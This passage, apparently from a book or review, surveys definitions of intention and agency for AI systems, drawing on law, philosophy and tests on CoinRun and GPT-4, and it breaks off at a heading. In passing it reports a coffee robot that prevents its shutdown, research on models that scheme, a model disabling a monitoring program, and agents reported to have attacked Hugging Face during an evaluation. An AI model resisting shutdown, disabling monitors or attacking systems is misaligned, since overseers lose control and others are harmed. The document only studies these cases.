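A trader commits the offence of spoofing if she places orders on an exchange intending to cancel them before anyone accepts, so as to mislead others about supply and demand. A trader who places the same orders but cancels them because the price has moved has done nothing wrong. Computer programs now do much of this trading. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that a prosecutor can hardly apply such a law to a program without a definition of what it means for a program to intend something.

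In English law, a person who makes a false statement commits deceit only if he knows it is false, or doesn't care whether it is true, and intends someone to act on it. Researchers who study lying and manipulation by AI systems have often avoided the question of intention. When Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector for language models in 2023, they left intention out of their definition of lying because nobody had clearly defined intention for such models.

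Ashton also considers the people who own and develop programs. An owner who uses a program to commit a crime is guilty, as he would be with any other tool. But a program may learn criminal behaviour that nobody wanted. According to Ashton, the law on abetting doesn't cover this case, because it requires someone else to have committed a crime, and in law a program can't commit one. A test for intention would let developers check a program before releasing it, and an owner who had refused to run the test would find it harder to plead ignorance.

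Sometimes a court can look at the programmer's mind instead of attributing intention to the program. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate, and the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake. The judges asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the pricing program, months before the trades. They could do this because the program always gave the same output for the same input. This approach may not work for a program that learns, because it may do things its programmer never considered.

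### Choice with commitment

Researchers began defining intention for artificial agents long before language models existed. Their agents reasoned from explicit beliefs and goals, which a designer could describe in a formal logic. *Intention is commitment with expectation* distinguishes logics that treat intention as a basic state, with its own symbol, from logics that define it in terms of other states. Rao and Georgeff (1991) took the first approach in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, where belief and desire are also basic, and Cohen and Levesque (1990) took the second in *Intention is choice with commitment*.

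Cohen and Levesque started from Bratman's idea that intentions are commitments. In their theory, an agent has a persistent goal if it wants something that it believes isn't yet the case, and will go on wanting it until it believes that it has succeeded or that it never can. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action after believing it was about to do it. The belief condition excludes doing the action by accident.

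They illustrated the difficulties with a household robot. Its owner asks for a beer, and the robot agrees but then decides to do something else, so he sends it back because it lacks commitment. After the repair, it brings the beer even though he has told it not to bother. The remedy is to make some commitments depend on a reason, so that the robot drops the goal when its owner no longer wants a beer. Finally he asks for the last bottle, and the robot carries it towards him and smashes it. The robot explains that it had to keep its commitment only until success became impossible. An agent that chose consistently wouldn't do this, because it still has the goal of delivering the bottle when it lifts its arm, and smashing the bottle conflicts with that goal.

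The theory also allows an agent to expect a side effect without intending it. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may be sure that it will hurt, but if it doesn't, he won't try to cause himself pain some other way.

This account best fits intentions about the future, because it describes how an agent keeps a goal over time. It is much harder to apply to a trained neural network, in which nobody has written down any goals. Even when designers did write goals down, calling them "intentions" was little evidence that the system intended anything. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who name a procedure UNDERSTAND and then assume that it understands.

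### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention for systems that learn. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had the outcome been guaranteed under that other action. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow without watering, she would no longer want to water them, so by this definition she intends to make them grow.

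The main example is Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the insurance at 100 and the fire at -20, and doesn't care about the car.

| | Bob burns the garage | Bob does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | 100 − 20 = 80 | 0 |
| He gets the insurance even without a fire | 80 | 100 |
| Alice's car is destroyed even without a fire | 80 | 0 |

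If Bob were going to get the insurance anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and the fire only 80, so he would no longer prefer the fire. He therefore intended to get the insurance. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still prefer the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

The same test covers the steps towards a goal. If lightning were certain to burn the garage down, Bob would have no reason to light the fire himself, so he intended to burn the garage. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that stops people from switching it off before it has fetched the coffee. If nobody could switch it off anyway, it would not take that step, so it intends to prevent people from switching it off. English law treats means in a similar way. In 1960 a court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still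 intended to corrupt the mayor.

Ward and colleagues define only one of Anscombe's three uses of "intention", the intention *with which* an agent acts. They distinguish it from acting intentionally and from intending to do something in the future. In legal terms, they define direct but not oblique intent. When they conclude that Bob didn't intend to destroy the car, they leave open whether he destroyed it intentionally, and many of the people who judged Knobe's chairman might say that Bob did.

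### Several reasons

The simple definition fails when an agent has more reasons than it needs. Alice gives 80 to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and reduces her tax. If each of these benefits is worth 50 to her, donating is worth 150 − 80 = 70. If people were going to get the help anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 50, so she would still donate. On the simple definition, she therefore didn't intend to help them. The same calculation applies to the other two benefits, so the definition implies that she donated without intending any of the three.

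Ward and colleagues therefore test sets of outcomes. An agent intended an outcome if it belongs to a set that, if guaranteed in full, would make another action just as good, and if no smaller part of that set would be enough. Any two of Alice's benefits are worth 100, which is more than 70, while one is not enough. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intended all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, which is worth nothing to her. Any set that includes the newsletter would do just as well without it, so she did not intend to receive it.

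The refined definition has an odd consequence if Bob dislikes Alice. Suppose that destroying her car is worth 10 to him, which makes the fire worth 90. A guarantee of the insurance alone would still make doing nothing better, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he is glad to. If destroying it is worth 30, the fire is worth 110. Neither guarantee alone would make doing nothing better, but together they would make it worth 130, so he intends both outcomes. The result changes at 20, the point at which he would have lit the fire just to destroy the car. That is a sensible boundary, but the ordinary word "intend" doesn't clearly have one there. A jury that heard how much Bob had looked forward to seeing the car destroyed might well say that he intended it at 10.

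### Chance and belief

A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. One signal never arrives, but the submarine chooses a direction at random and sails into the mines. The spy wanted this outcome but didn't cause it. To handle such cases, Ward and colleagues guarantee the outcome only in particular circumstances, and in no more of them than are needed to make the other action as good as the one chosen. Guaranteeing an outcome that would have happened anyway makes no difference, so the definition excludes those circumstances. They prove that, under this definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision was a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

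An agent can intend an unlikely outcome. A robot surgeon operates on a patient who has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it. If survival is worth 100, operating is worth 10 on average. If the patient dies, the robot did not intend his death, because guaranteeing that he would also die without surgery leaves that option worth 0, still less than operating. If he lives, the robot intended his survival. Ashton requires any legal definition to allow for unlikely intended outcomes too. In his example, an assassin who hits his victim from so far away that he knew he would probably miss should not escape a murder charge on the grounds that the odds were against him.

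Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on the agent's beliefs. In Roderick Chisholm's example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model of the world, the pedestrian and the uncle are two people, and he had no wish to run over the pedestrian, so he did not intend to kill his uncle in this way.

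Applying this *subjective* version requires knowing what the agent believes and how much it values each outcome. Researchers can't yet determine this from a large neural network, so Ward and colleagues also give a *behavioural* version. They guarantee an outcome in the real environment and see whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the system intended the outcome, subject to the same rule about smallest sets.

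The versions provably agree under two conditions. The system must choose the best course of action however anyone alters its environment, and it must stick to its original course only when that is strictly better than the alternative. The second condition is needed to handle ties. Suppose the fire costs Bob nothing. If he is guaranteed the insurance, burning the garage and doing nothing are both worth 100. On the subjective version he intends to get the insurance, but he might light the fire anyway, in which case an observer would see no change in his behaviour.

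Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version covers a very wide range of systems. Under this definition, a thermostat intends to warm a room because it stops heating when the room is already warm. They reply that the definition is more appropriate the better we can describe a system as choosing rationally, but they don't say how well that description must fit.

### Tests on a game player and on language models

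In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a level and tries to collect a coin. One program trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, and another trained on levels with the coin in various places. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the first program, it ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. In the same test, the second program no longer headed for the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second program intended to get the coin. This is a good result for their definition, because both programs collect the coin on ordinary levels and an observer would credit them with the same aim.

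They also tested GPT-4, a 2023 language model. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to make him seek help. In another test, they instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but not if he had said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get him to say "monkey".

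In one test, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition awkwardly implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have identified the explosive until the user named it, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the new wording may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

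In CoinRun, researchers can move the coin to guarantee that the agent gets it, but in a conversation they can guarantee an outcome only by adding words, which may affect the model in other ways. The notice that silences a visitor by its enormous red letters raised the same problem. A control would help, such as a sentence that mentions an ambulance but says that none is available. If GPT-4 also recommended aspirin in that case, its change of advice would be little evidence of what it had intended.

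Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned the definition into multiple-choice tests. For example, a user with a headache asks what to do, and the model chooses between suggestions. The researchers then tell the model that the user has already followed its suggestion, and ask it to choose again. The model scores a point for intending to help only if both choices are helpful and the second differs from the first. The smallest models scored lowest, while GPT-4 and the largest models from several other companies scored close to perfect.

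Another set of questions tested whether models would intend something unethical as a means to a goal. In one, the only suitable job for the user was his superior's, and the model could advise him to discuss his ambitions or to spread rumours about her. A second version omitted the statement that no other job would do. A model that chose at random would score 0.25 for harmful intention. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama scored lowest, even though it typically chose the unethical option in both versions. Because removing the reason for the rumours didn't change its choice, the definition did not count them as a means to the job.

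### What the modeller decides

Ward and colleagues based their definition on one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already used the idea of a smallest set to identify which *variables* an agent intends to affect, such as whether a patient lives. They took the intended outcome to be the best one that the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that this picks out the wrong outcomes. A student may revise to pass an exam, knowing that with luck she might get the top mark in the country. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, she intends to get the top mark and does not intend merely to pass. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that people tend to say an agent *hopes* for an outcome that depends heavily on luck.

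Under both definitions, what an agent intends depends heavily on how someone describes the situation. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an agent diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the agent intends to kill the man if the model uses a single variable for hitting him and for his death, but intends only to hit him if the model uses separate variables. They suggest using one variable if the agent can't imagine the man surviving. That is plausible, but a defence lawyer and a prosecutor would probably choose different models.

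The result also depends on which alternative we compare the action with. For example, a man takes a job that pays well (worth 5 to him) and impresses his girlfriend (worth 3). Working costs him 1, so the job is worth 7. Another job would pay the same and cost him the same effort, but it would please his parents (worth 2) instead of impressing his girlfriend, for a total of 6. If we compare the job he took with not working, he intends both the money and impressing his girlfriend, because getting only one of them without working would be worth less than 7, while getting both would be worth 8. If we compare it with the other job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money either way. This matches how we use Anscombe's question "Why?". "Why did you get a job?" and "Why did you take that one?" have different answers, and both answers can be true of the same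 man.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are less convincing about Davidson's climber, whose wish to be rid of his companion unnerves him so much that he lets go of the rope. They require that an agent could have done something else, and say that the climber had no alternative at the moment he let go. But someone has to decide to leave the alternative out of the model, and the main reason to do so is that we already think he let go by accident. Their definition doesn't explain what makes this an accident, which is what Davidson wanted to know.

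### A definition for courts

Ashton based his definition on case law rather than philosophy because he thinks a definition based on legal precedent is more likely to protect programmers. He lists twelve requirements. For example, the agent must foresee the result by its own judgment, and whether it intended the result must not depend on whether it succeeded. If it intends an end, it must also intend the necessary means. Ward and colleagues select seven of Ashton's requirements and claim that their definition meets all of them except the requirement that an agent can obliquely intend side effects.

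Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at the result. The agent aims at the result explicitly if it wants the result. It also counts as aiming at the result if it could have taken another action that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

This last provision is too broad. It implies that Bob directly intended to destroy Alice's car, although he didn't care about it, because he could have left his garage alone and knew that the car would then be safe. By the same reasoning, the man who bombs an aeroplane for the insurance directly intends to kill the crew, which leaves hardly anything for oblique intent to cover. Ashton replies, correctly, that courts infer people's aims from their choices, but courts treat the choice as *evidence* of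 the aim, which other evidence may outweigh. Ashton's definition lets the choice settle what the aim is, and so treats what Wittgenstein would call a symptom as a criterion.

Under the usual legal test, a defendant obliquely intends a side effect if he knew it was virtually certain. Suppose a man plants a bomb to destroy cargo, but its fuse works only one time in ten. The crew's deaths are then unlikely, so under this test he does not intend them. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton follows the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, in considering only the cases in which the main aim succeeds. If the bomb destroys the cargo, the crew will almost certainly die, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths however unreliable the fuse is.

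Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes to measure intention by degrees. The measure compares how likely an agent made an event with the lowest and highest likelihoods it could have given it. If a self-driving car could have kept the risk of a collision as low as 10 per cent or raised it to 90, and it drove so that the risk was 80, it scores seven eighths, because it raised the risk by 70 of a possible 80 points. This helps an investigator separate accidents from something more suspicious, particularly after comparing many similar situations. But it can't separate aims from side effects. Bob's fire made the destruction of the car as likely as he could have made it, so he would get the highest possible score whether the destruction was his aim or a side effect.

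### Can an agent intend without a model of the world?

Many programs learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive rewards and become more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. Some also learn a model of the world and use it to predict what their actions will do. "Model-free" programs learn only which action to take in each situation, so it is unclear how they could foresee anything. An agent meets Ashton's requirements for intention only if it can predict the results of its actions from its own causal model.

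Ashton and Franklin nevertheless argue that model-free programs can have intentions. People also act intentionally out of habit, without working out the consequences each time. We can say that a program wants a result if it receives a reward for it, and training made the program's actions more likely *because* they led to that result. This comes close to Duff's definition of direct intent, though Ashton and Franklin admit that they may be stretching the word "belief". They also propose a version of Duff's test of failure. Many model-free programs estimate how much reward to expect from each situation, and a sharp drop in the estimate would be a kind of disappointment. Ashton and Franklin conclude that we can ascribe intentions to a model-free program only if we consider it together with its training environment.

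Under the behavioural definition of Ward and colleagues, whether a program intends to get its reward depends on the individual program. Suppose a program has learnt to run through a maze for a reward. If it still runs through the maze when the reward is guaranteed at the start, it didn't intend to get the reward, even though the reward explains why it runs. Ashton and Franklin could say that it did, because they take its training into account. Psychologists have made a similar distinction in animals. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar and then made the sugar repellent to them. Rats with little training pressed less, but heavily trained rats kept pressing, apparently out of habit.

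A program trained by a "model-free" method may still have a model of the world, because the label describes how the program learns and not what it has learnt. Both CoinRun programs learnt by a model-free method, and one of them adapted when the coin moved. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have proved that any agent that adapts well enough to a wide range of changes must have learnt an approximately correct causal model of its environment. So the more reliably a program passes the behavioural test, the weaker the objection that it has no model of the world.

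### Objections to ascribing intentions

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warns against using words such as "knows" and "believes" too freely for language models. When we ask a model who first walked on the Moon and it answers "Neil Armstrong", we have really asked which words are likely to come next, given the text it learned from. Shanahan accepts this kind of language as shorthand when it misleads nobody, as when people say that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed. But a language model talks so much like a person that we may forget we are using shorthand.

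Ward and colleagues think that a precise, testable definition avoids this problem. It does prevent vagueness, but someone who reads that GPT-4 intended to make a user call an ambulance may also expect it to care whether the ambulance comes, or to return to the subject later. The test covers neither, though both usually accompany intention in people. Ward, Yang and colleagues take more account of Shanahan's warning by ascribing intentions to the character that a model plays, based on how consistently it behaves.

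In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a related complaint about research on whether AI systems "scheme", that is, secretly pursue goals their developers don't share. They think this research relies on striking anecdotes, ascribes human traits too readily and lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming, repeating the mistakes of attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. For example, when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", some people took this for a new compound word, though she may only have been naming two things in front of her.

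Their complaint is about the quality of the evidence, and it leaves open the possibility that AI systems have intentions. The definitions in this section could supply part of what they ask for. Suppose a model disables a monitoring program while working on a task. Researchers could run the task again after telling the model that the monitor will not interfere with the task. If the model still disables the monitor, it probably wasn't doing so to protect its task.

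In August 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that the OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face in July seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation they were taking was scored. METR might have inferred this motive from what the agents wrote about their reasons, from the pattern of what they did, or from what they would have done if someone had explained the scoring to them beforehand. These criteria can support different conclusions, and only the last is the test that Ward and colleagues propose.

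### Liability without intention

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI systems don't have intentions as people do, so laws that depend on intention might let those who use such systems escape liability. They recommend objective standards, which avoid the question of what the system intended and which the law already applies to people in many areas. A court can ask whether someone took reasonable care, or presume that they intended the foreseeable consequences of their actions. If a chatbot invents a crime and accuses a real person of it, for example, a court would ask whether the company that built it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such inventions, rather than whether the chatbot meant to lie.

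This is a practical solution for most accidental harm, and it places responsibility on people who can pay damages and improve the product. It may also have drawbacks. Ashton reports Ryan Abbott's view that a single legal standard for human drivers and self-driving cars will in effect become much stricter for people as the cars improve. This would mean fewer deaths on the roads, but Ashton adds that in other areas, such as trading on an exchange, holding people to a machine's standard might bring no such benefit and might put some of them out of work.

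Objective standards help less when an act is wrong because of the intention behind it. Ashton and Franklin make this point about deception and about companies that act to drive competitors out of business. Regulators could deal with spoofing by forbidding certain patterns of orders and cancellations, regardless of who places them or why, but they would then punish some traders who had only changed their minds.

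## Definitions of agency for artificial systems

A regulator who stops using intention as a criterion must still say which systems a rule covers. "Agent" is now the usual word for AI systems that do things as well as answer questions, but it already had several uses. An estate agent sells a house for its owner, a bleaching agent whitens cloth though it has no desires, and philosophers call anyone who acts an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI agents, reports that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition.

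Four systems make it easier to compare definitions of agency. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it is warmer. A chess program looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best one. A chatbot is a language model that only answers messages. The fourth system is the same model with a "harness". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for the ordinary computer code that runs a model repeatedly, carries out the commands it writes and shows it the results. If asked to repair a program, this system can read the files, change them, run the tests and try again for hundreds of steps.

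### If its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions influenced the world in a different way and they knew it. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learnt that its customers cared more about price. The definition excludes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Nobody thinks the rock is trying to stop the water, since it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

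Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse gets where it is heading only three times out of four and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it heads left, 30 per cent. If the experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left and let the mouse discover this over many trials, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. It will also head left if they keep the cheese mostly on the right but make the floor so icy that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four.

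Two further experiments show that the mouse chooses its direction in order to get cheese. If it gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it stops adjusting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If the experimenters put it on a random square whichever way it heads, it stops adjusting to where the cheese is, so it had been choosing its direction because of where it would lead. A weathercock also responds to the world, but it would keep turning with the wind even if nothing depended on which way it pointed.

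Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies agents and their goals, provided that the agents always choose what is best for them and a few other conditions hold. One of these conditions excludes a case that matters for AI, in which a person and a robot share a goal and the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent.

By this definition, the thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters worked that way, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Most programs trained by reinforcement also count only together with their training, because training would have produced different behaviour in a different world but the finished program no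 longer changes. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. A drawback is that the definition also counts a hammer together with its makers as an agent, since the hammer would have a different head if nails were made differently.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result of Kenton and colleagues' procedure depends on how one describes the situation. They separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse is, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is, which describe how the ordinary ones depend on one another. They don't define what makes a variable a mechanism, and one can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables. The procedure finds an agent only in the description that includes them.

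### What predicts it best

Kenton and colleagues took the idea that agents are moved by reasons from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. His own test, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is simpler. He says we can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as rational, which means working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation and expecting it to act accordingly. If the third method works reliably and gives predictions the others don't, the system has beliefs and goals in the only sense Dennett thinks matters.

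It is hard to predict a strong chess program without attributing beliefs and goals to it. Nobody can work out its next move by reading its code, but anyone who knows the game can expect it to save its queen. Dennett pointed out that we could also say a lectern wants to stay where it is, but we would learn nothing new about lecterns. Describing a thermostat this way adds little more. Saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder gives the right prediction, but so does a short description of the switch.

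One objection is that this makes agency depend on who is predicting. A being that could calculate the path of every atom would not need to attribute beliefs and goals to anything, so it seems that nothing would be an agent to it. Dennett replied that this being would miss patterns that are really there. It could predict the exact movements of a man ordering shares from his broker but fail to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. This is a good reply, but it still makes agency a pattern in behaviour, and some patterns are accidental. Kenton and colleagues object that the rock in the pipe would pass a formal version of Dennett's test, under which a system is an agent if we can describe its behaviour more briefly by naming its goal.

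### Lists and scales

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023) identifies four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination, but does not define where agency begins. A more agentic system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it ("underspecification"), affects the world without a person in between, acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective, and plans by making decisions that depend on one another over a long period. For example, someone who reviews the literature on a topic with a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the summary, whereas a more agentic system could do all this given only the topic.

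One account of agency rejects the assumption that developers fully control what their programs do. It compares a program to an employee whose employer assigns a task without dictating every step. This doesn't necessarily shift the blame to the program, since courts can hold employers liable for harm caused by an employee they chose carelessly.

Chan and colleagues deliberately adopt a cluster view of agency, but it is hard to apply consistently. They say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because the robots affect only the product they are making. Yet a welding robot acts directly on the world in pursuit of an objective, so it has at least two of the four characteristics to some degree. Chan and colleagues therefore rely on an unstated threshold when they deny it any agency.

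Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score each system from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is how far the system can act without direction, and they adapted its scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Efficacy depends on both how much the system can change and where it acts, which may be a simulation, the physical world, or a setting where it has influence only through people. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim, through many subgoals that the system must balance, to goals it generates itself. Generality runs from one task to everything people can do with their minds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't count a system as an agent if it has no goal or can't affect its surroundings.

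Seven definitions of "agent" from computer science don't all contain the core properties that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say unify them, such as autonomy and generality. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, calls an agent anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. It mentions neither goals nor autonomy, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel admit that generality isn't explicit in every definition. The definitions overlap much as games do, with some sharing one feature and some another.

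### What a bacterium has

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions that Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set for agency in 2009. It has individuality, because its metabolism continually produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It has norms of its own, because sugar keeps this process going and poison stops it, so some things are good or bad *for the bacterium* whatever anyone else wants. And it is the source of what it does, because it regulates its contact with its surroundings by swimming towards the sugar. This last condition excludes a patient in a nurse's care, because the nurse is the one doing what is good for him.

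Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the conditions to ChatGPT and conclude that it is an automaton that can hold a conversation. It doesn't produce or maintain itself, people set the objective that shaped it in training, and it does nothing until someone sends it a message. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes to guide what he does. A harness with memory and tools brings a model closer to meeting the condition about the source of action, but not the other two.

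Some of their evidence is out of date. They say a language model never notices its own mistakes unless someone asks, but models trained to reason at length often go back and correct a step unprompted. This wouldn't change their verdict, because they would reply that the standard of correctness still came from outside.

A hunger striker is a harder case for Barandiaran and Almendros, since he plainly acts, yet what he does harms his metabolism. They allow for this by adding a second level, on which a person is also a network of habits that sustains itself through action, with norms that come from his identity. But this makes their condition for agency less clearly about life. An artificial system could conceivably keep notes on its own past, act on them and become more set in its ways as it does so. They could fairly ask whether anything is really at stake for such a system, but they would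 need to say how to tell.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that none of these disputes has an answer until someone makes a set of choices they call a reference frame. They divide the 2009 conditions into four and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a choice.

- An agent needs a boundary, and there are often several plausible ones. The physicist Niels Bohr remarked that a person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
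- It must be the source of its actions. Whether a causal test finds such a source depends on which variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues say themselves.
- It must have a goal, but every system behaves *as if* it had one. A broken thermostat that always gives the same setting could have the goal of giving that setting. We need some principle to tell real goals from trivial ones.
- It must adapt. A program that always responds to the same input in the same way adapts if any change of output counts, and doesn't if only a change in its rule counts.

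Since agency consists of all four, they conclude that it is relative to a frame too. They also call the choices arbitrary.

The argument that agency depends on a frame of reference is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The speed of a train also depends on a frame, and we still have good reasons to measure it from the track. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, however, while Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. They leave a formal definition of frames, and how to choose one, to future work. Dependence on a frame also doesn't mean that the result changes with every frame. Abel and colleagues claim only that, in some cases, two plausible choices of variables give opposite results. A person deciding where to eat would be an agent in any frame worth using, and an ordinary rock would not. The choice of frame matters most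 for systems in between, which include most of the systems people argue about.

### The four systems compared

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores are for AlphaGo (which plays Go rather than chess), ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The thermostat's scores, and any verdicts in the other rows that the text above does not report, come from applying the definitions.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Chatbot | Model with tools |
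|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | No, unless we include its designers | No, unless we include its makers | Unclear | Probably |
| Dennett | Barely | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Very little agency | Some | Some | A good deal |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality) | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 3 |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | No | No | No | No, but closer on one condition |
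| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

Even tests that look alike can give different results for the thermostat. It passed the test for intention, which guarantees the outcome, but it fails Kenton and colleagues' test, which changes what the switch does. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, it gets a 3 for efficacy, which is odd because Claude with tools gets the same score. The thermostat can change only one thing, but the scale gives a lot of weight to changes in the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scale as a rough guide that needs refinement.

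Dennett and Kenton disagree about the chess program because they consider different circumstances. In losing chess, the winner is the player who gets rid of all their pieces first. An ordinary chess program entered in this game would still protect its queen. Predictions that assume it wants to win would then fail, but Dennett requires them to succeed only in the circumstances a system normally meets. A programmer could change the file that contains the rules, but it is unclear whether this would be informing the program, as one informs a person, or building a new one.

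The same difficulty is worse for the chatbot. If you tell it that someone will read its answers aloud over the telephone, it stops using tables. Kenton and colleagues say that people reliably pass their test, partly because we can tell them in plain language that their actions have different effects, while a finished program that no longer learns generally fails. The chatbot is a finished program that we can also tell in plain language. Its rule for turning messages into answers has stayed the same if our model of the situation includes your message as something the chatbot observes, but seems to have changed if we leave the message out. The chatbot might also keep avoiding tables after you tell it that nobody will hear the answer, in which case it wasn't avoiding them for the sake of the result.

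Chan and colleagues would probably rank the chess program at least as high as the chatbot, since it plans further ahead and pursues a clearer objective. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores favour the chatbot, mainly because they include generality, which Chan and colleagues leave out. The disagreement is about which properties count towards agency, not about any fact concerning the two systems.

The model with tools can discover that the effects of its actions have changed. If a command stops working, it sees the error and tries another. It ranks highest in nearly every row. The exception is the row for Barandiaran and Almendros, who ask where its goals came from, which no test of its performance could show. The chatbot contains the same language model, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the harness and from what people allow the model to do.

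### Laws, standards and official reports

The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions began to apply in February 2025, defines "AI system" but not "agent". Guidelines that the European Commission published that month divide the definition into seven elements, including "varying levels of autonomy" and explicit or implicit objectives. The requirement that a system infer from its input how to produce its output decides most cases. The guidelines exclude, for example, a chess program that searches through moves and scores them by a method its programmers wrote. A simple thermostat is also excluded, but a language model qualifies whether it is used as a chatbot or given tools.

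California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, also lets the level of autonomy vary. It defines the models it focuses on by a single condition, that training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company can check whether a model meets this condition, but the condition does not explain what agency is.

Other official definitions do use the word "agent". The international standard for AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This is close to the textbook definition of 1995, and a thermostat arguably meets it. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 has a much stricter definition, under which agents are general-purpose systems that make plans, adapt as they carry out multi-step tasks, and interact with their environment with little or no human oversight. This includes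 the model with tools and excludes the other three. But the report doesn't specify how much oversight is too much. If an engineer has to approve every command, the same model doing the same work may no longer be an agent, and it is unclear how many approvals she would have to skip for it to become one again.

### The price of each kind

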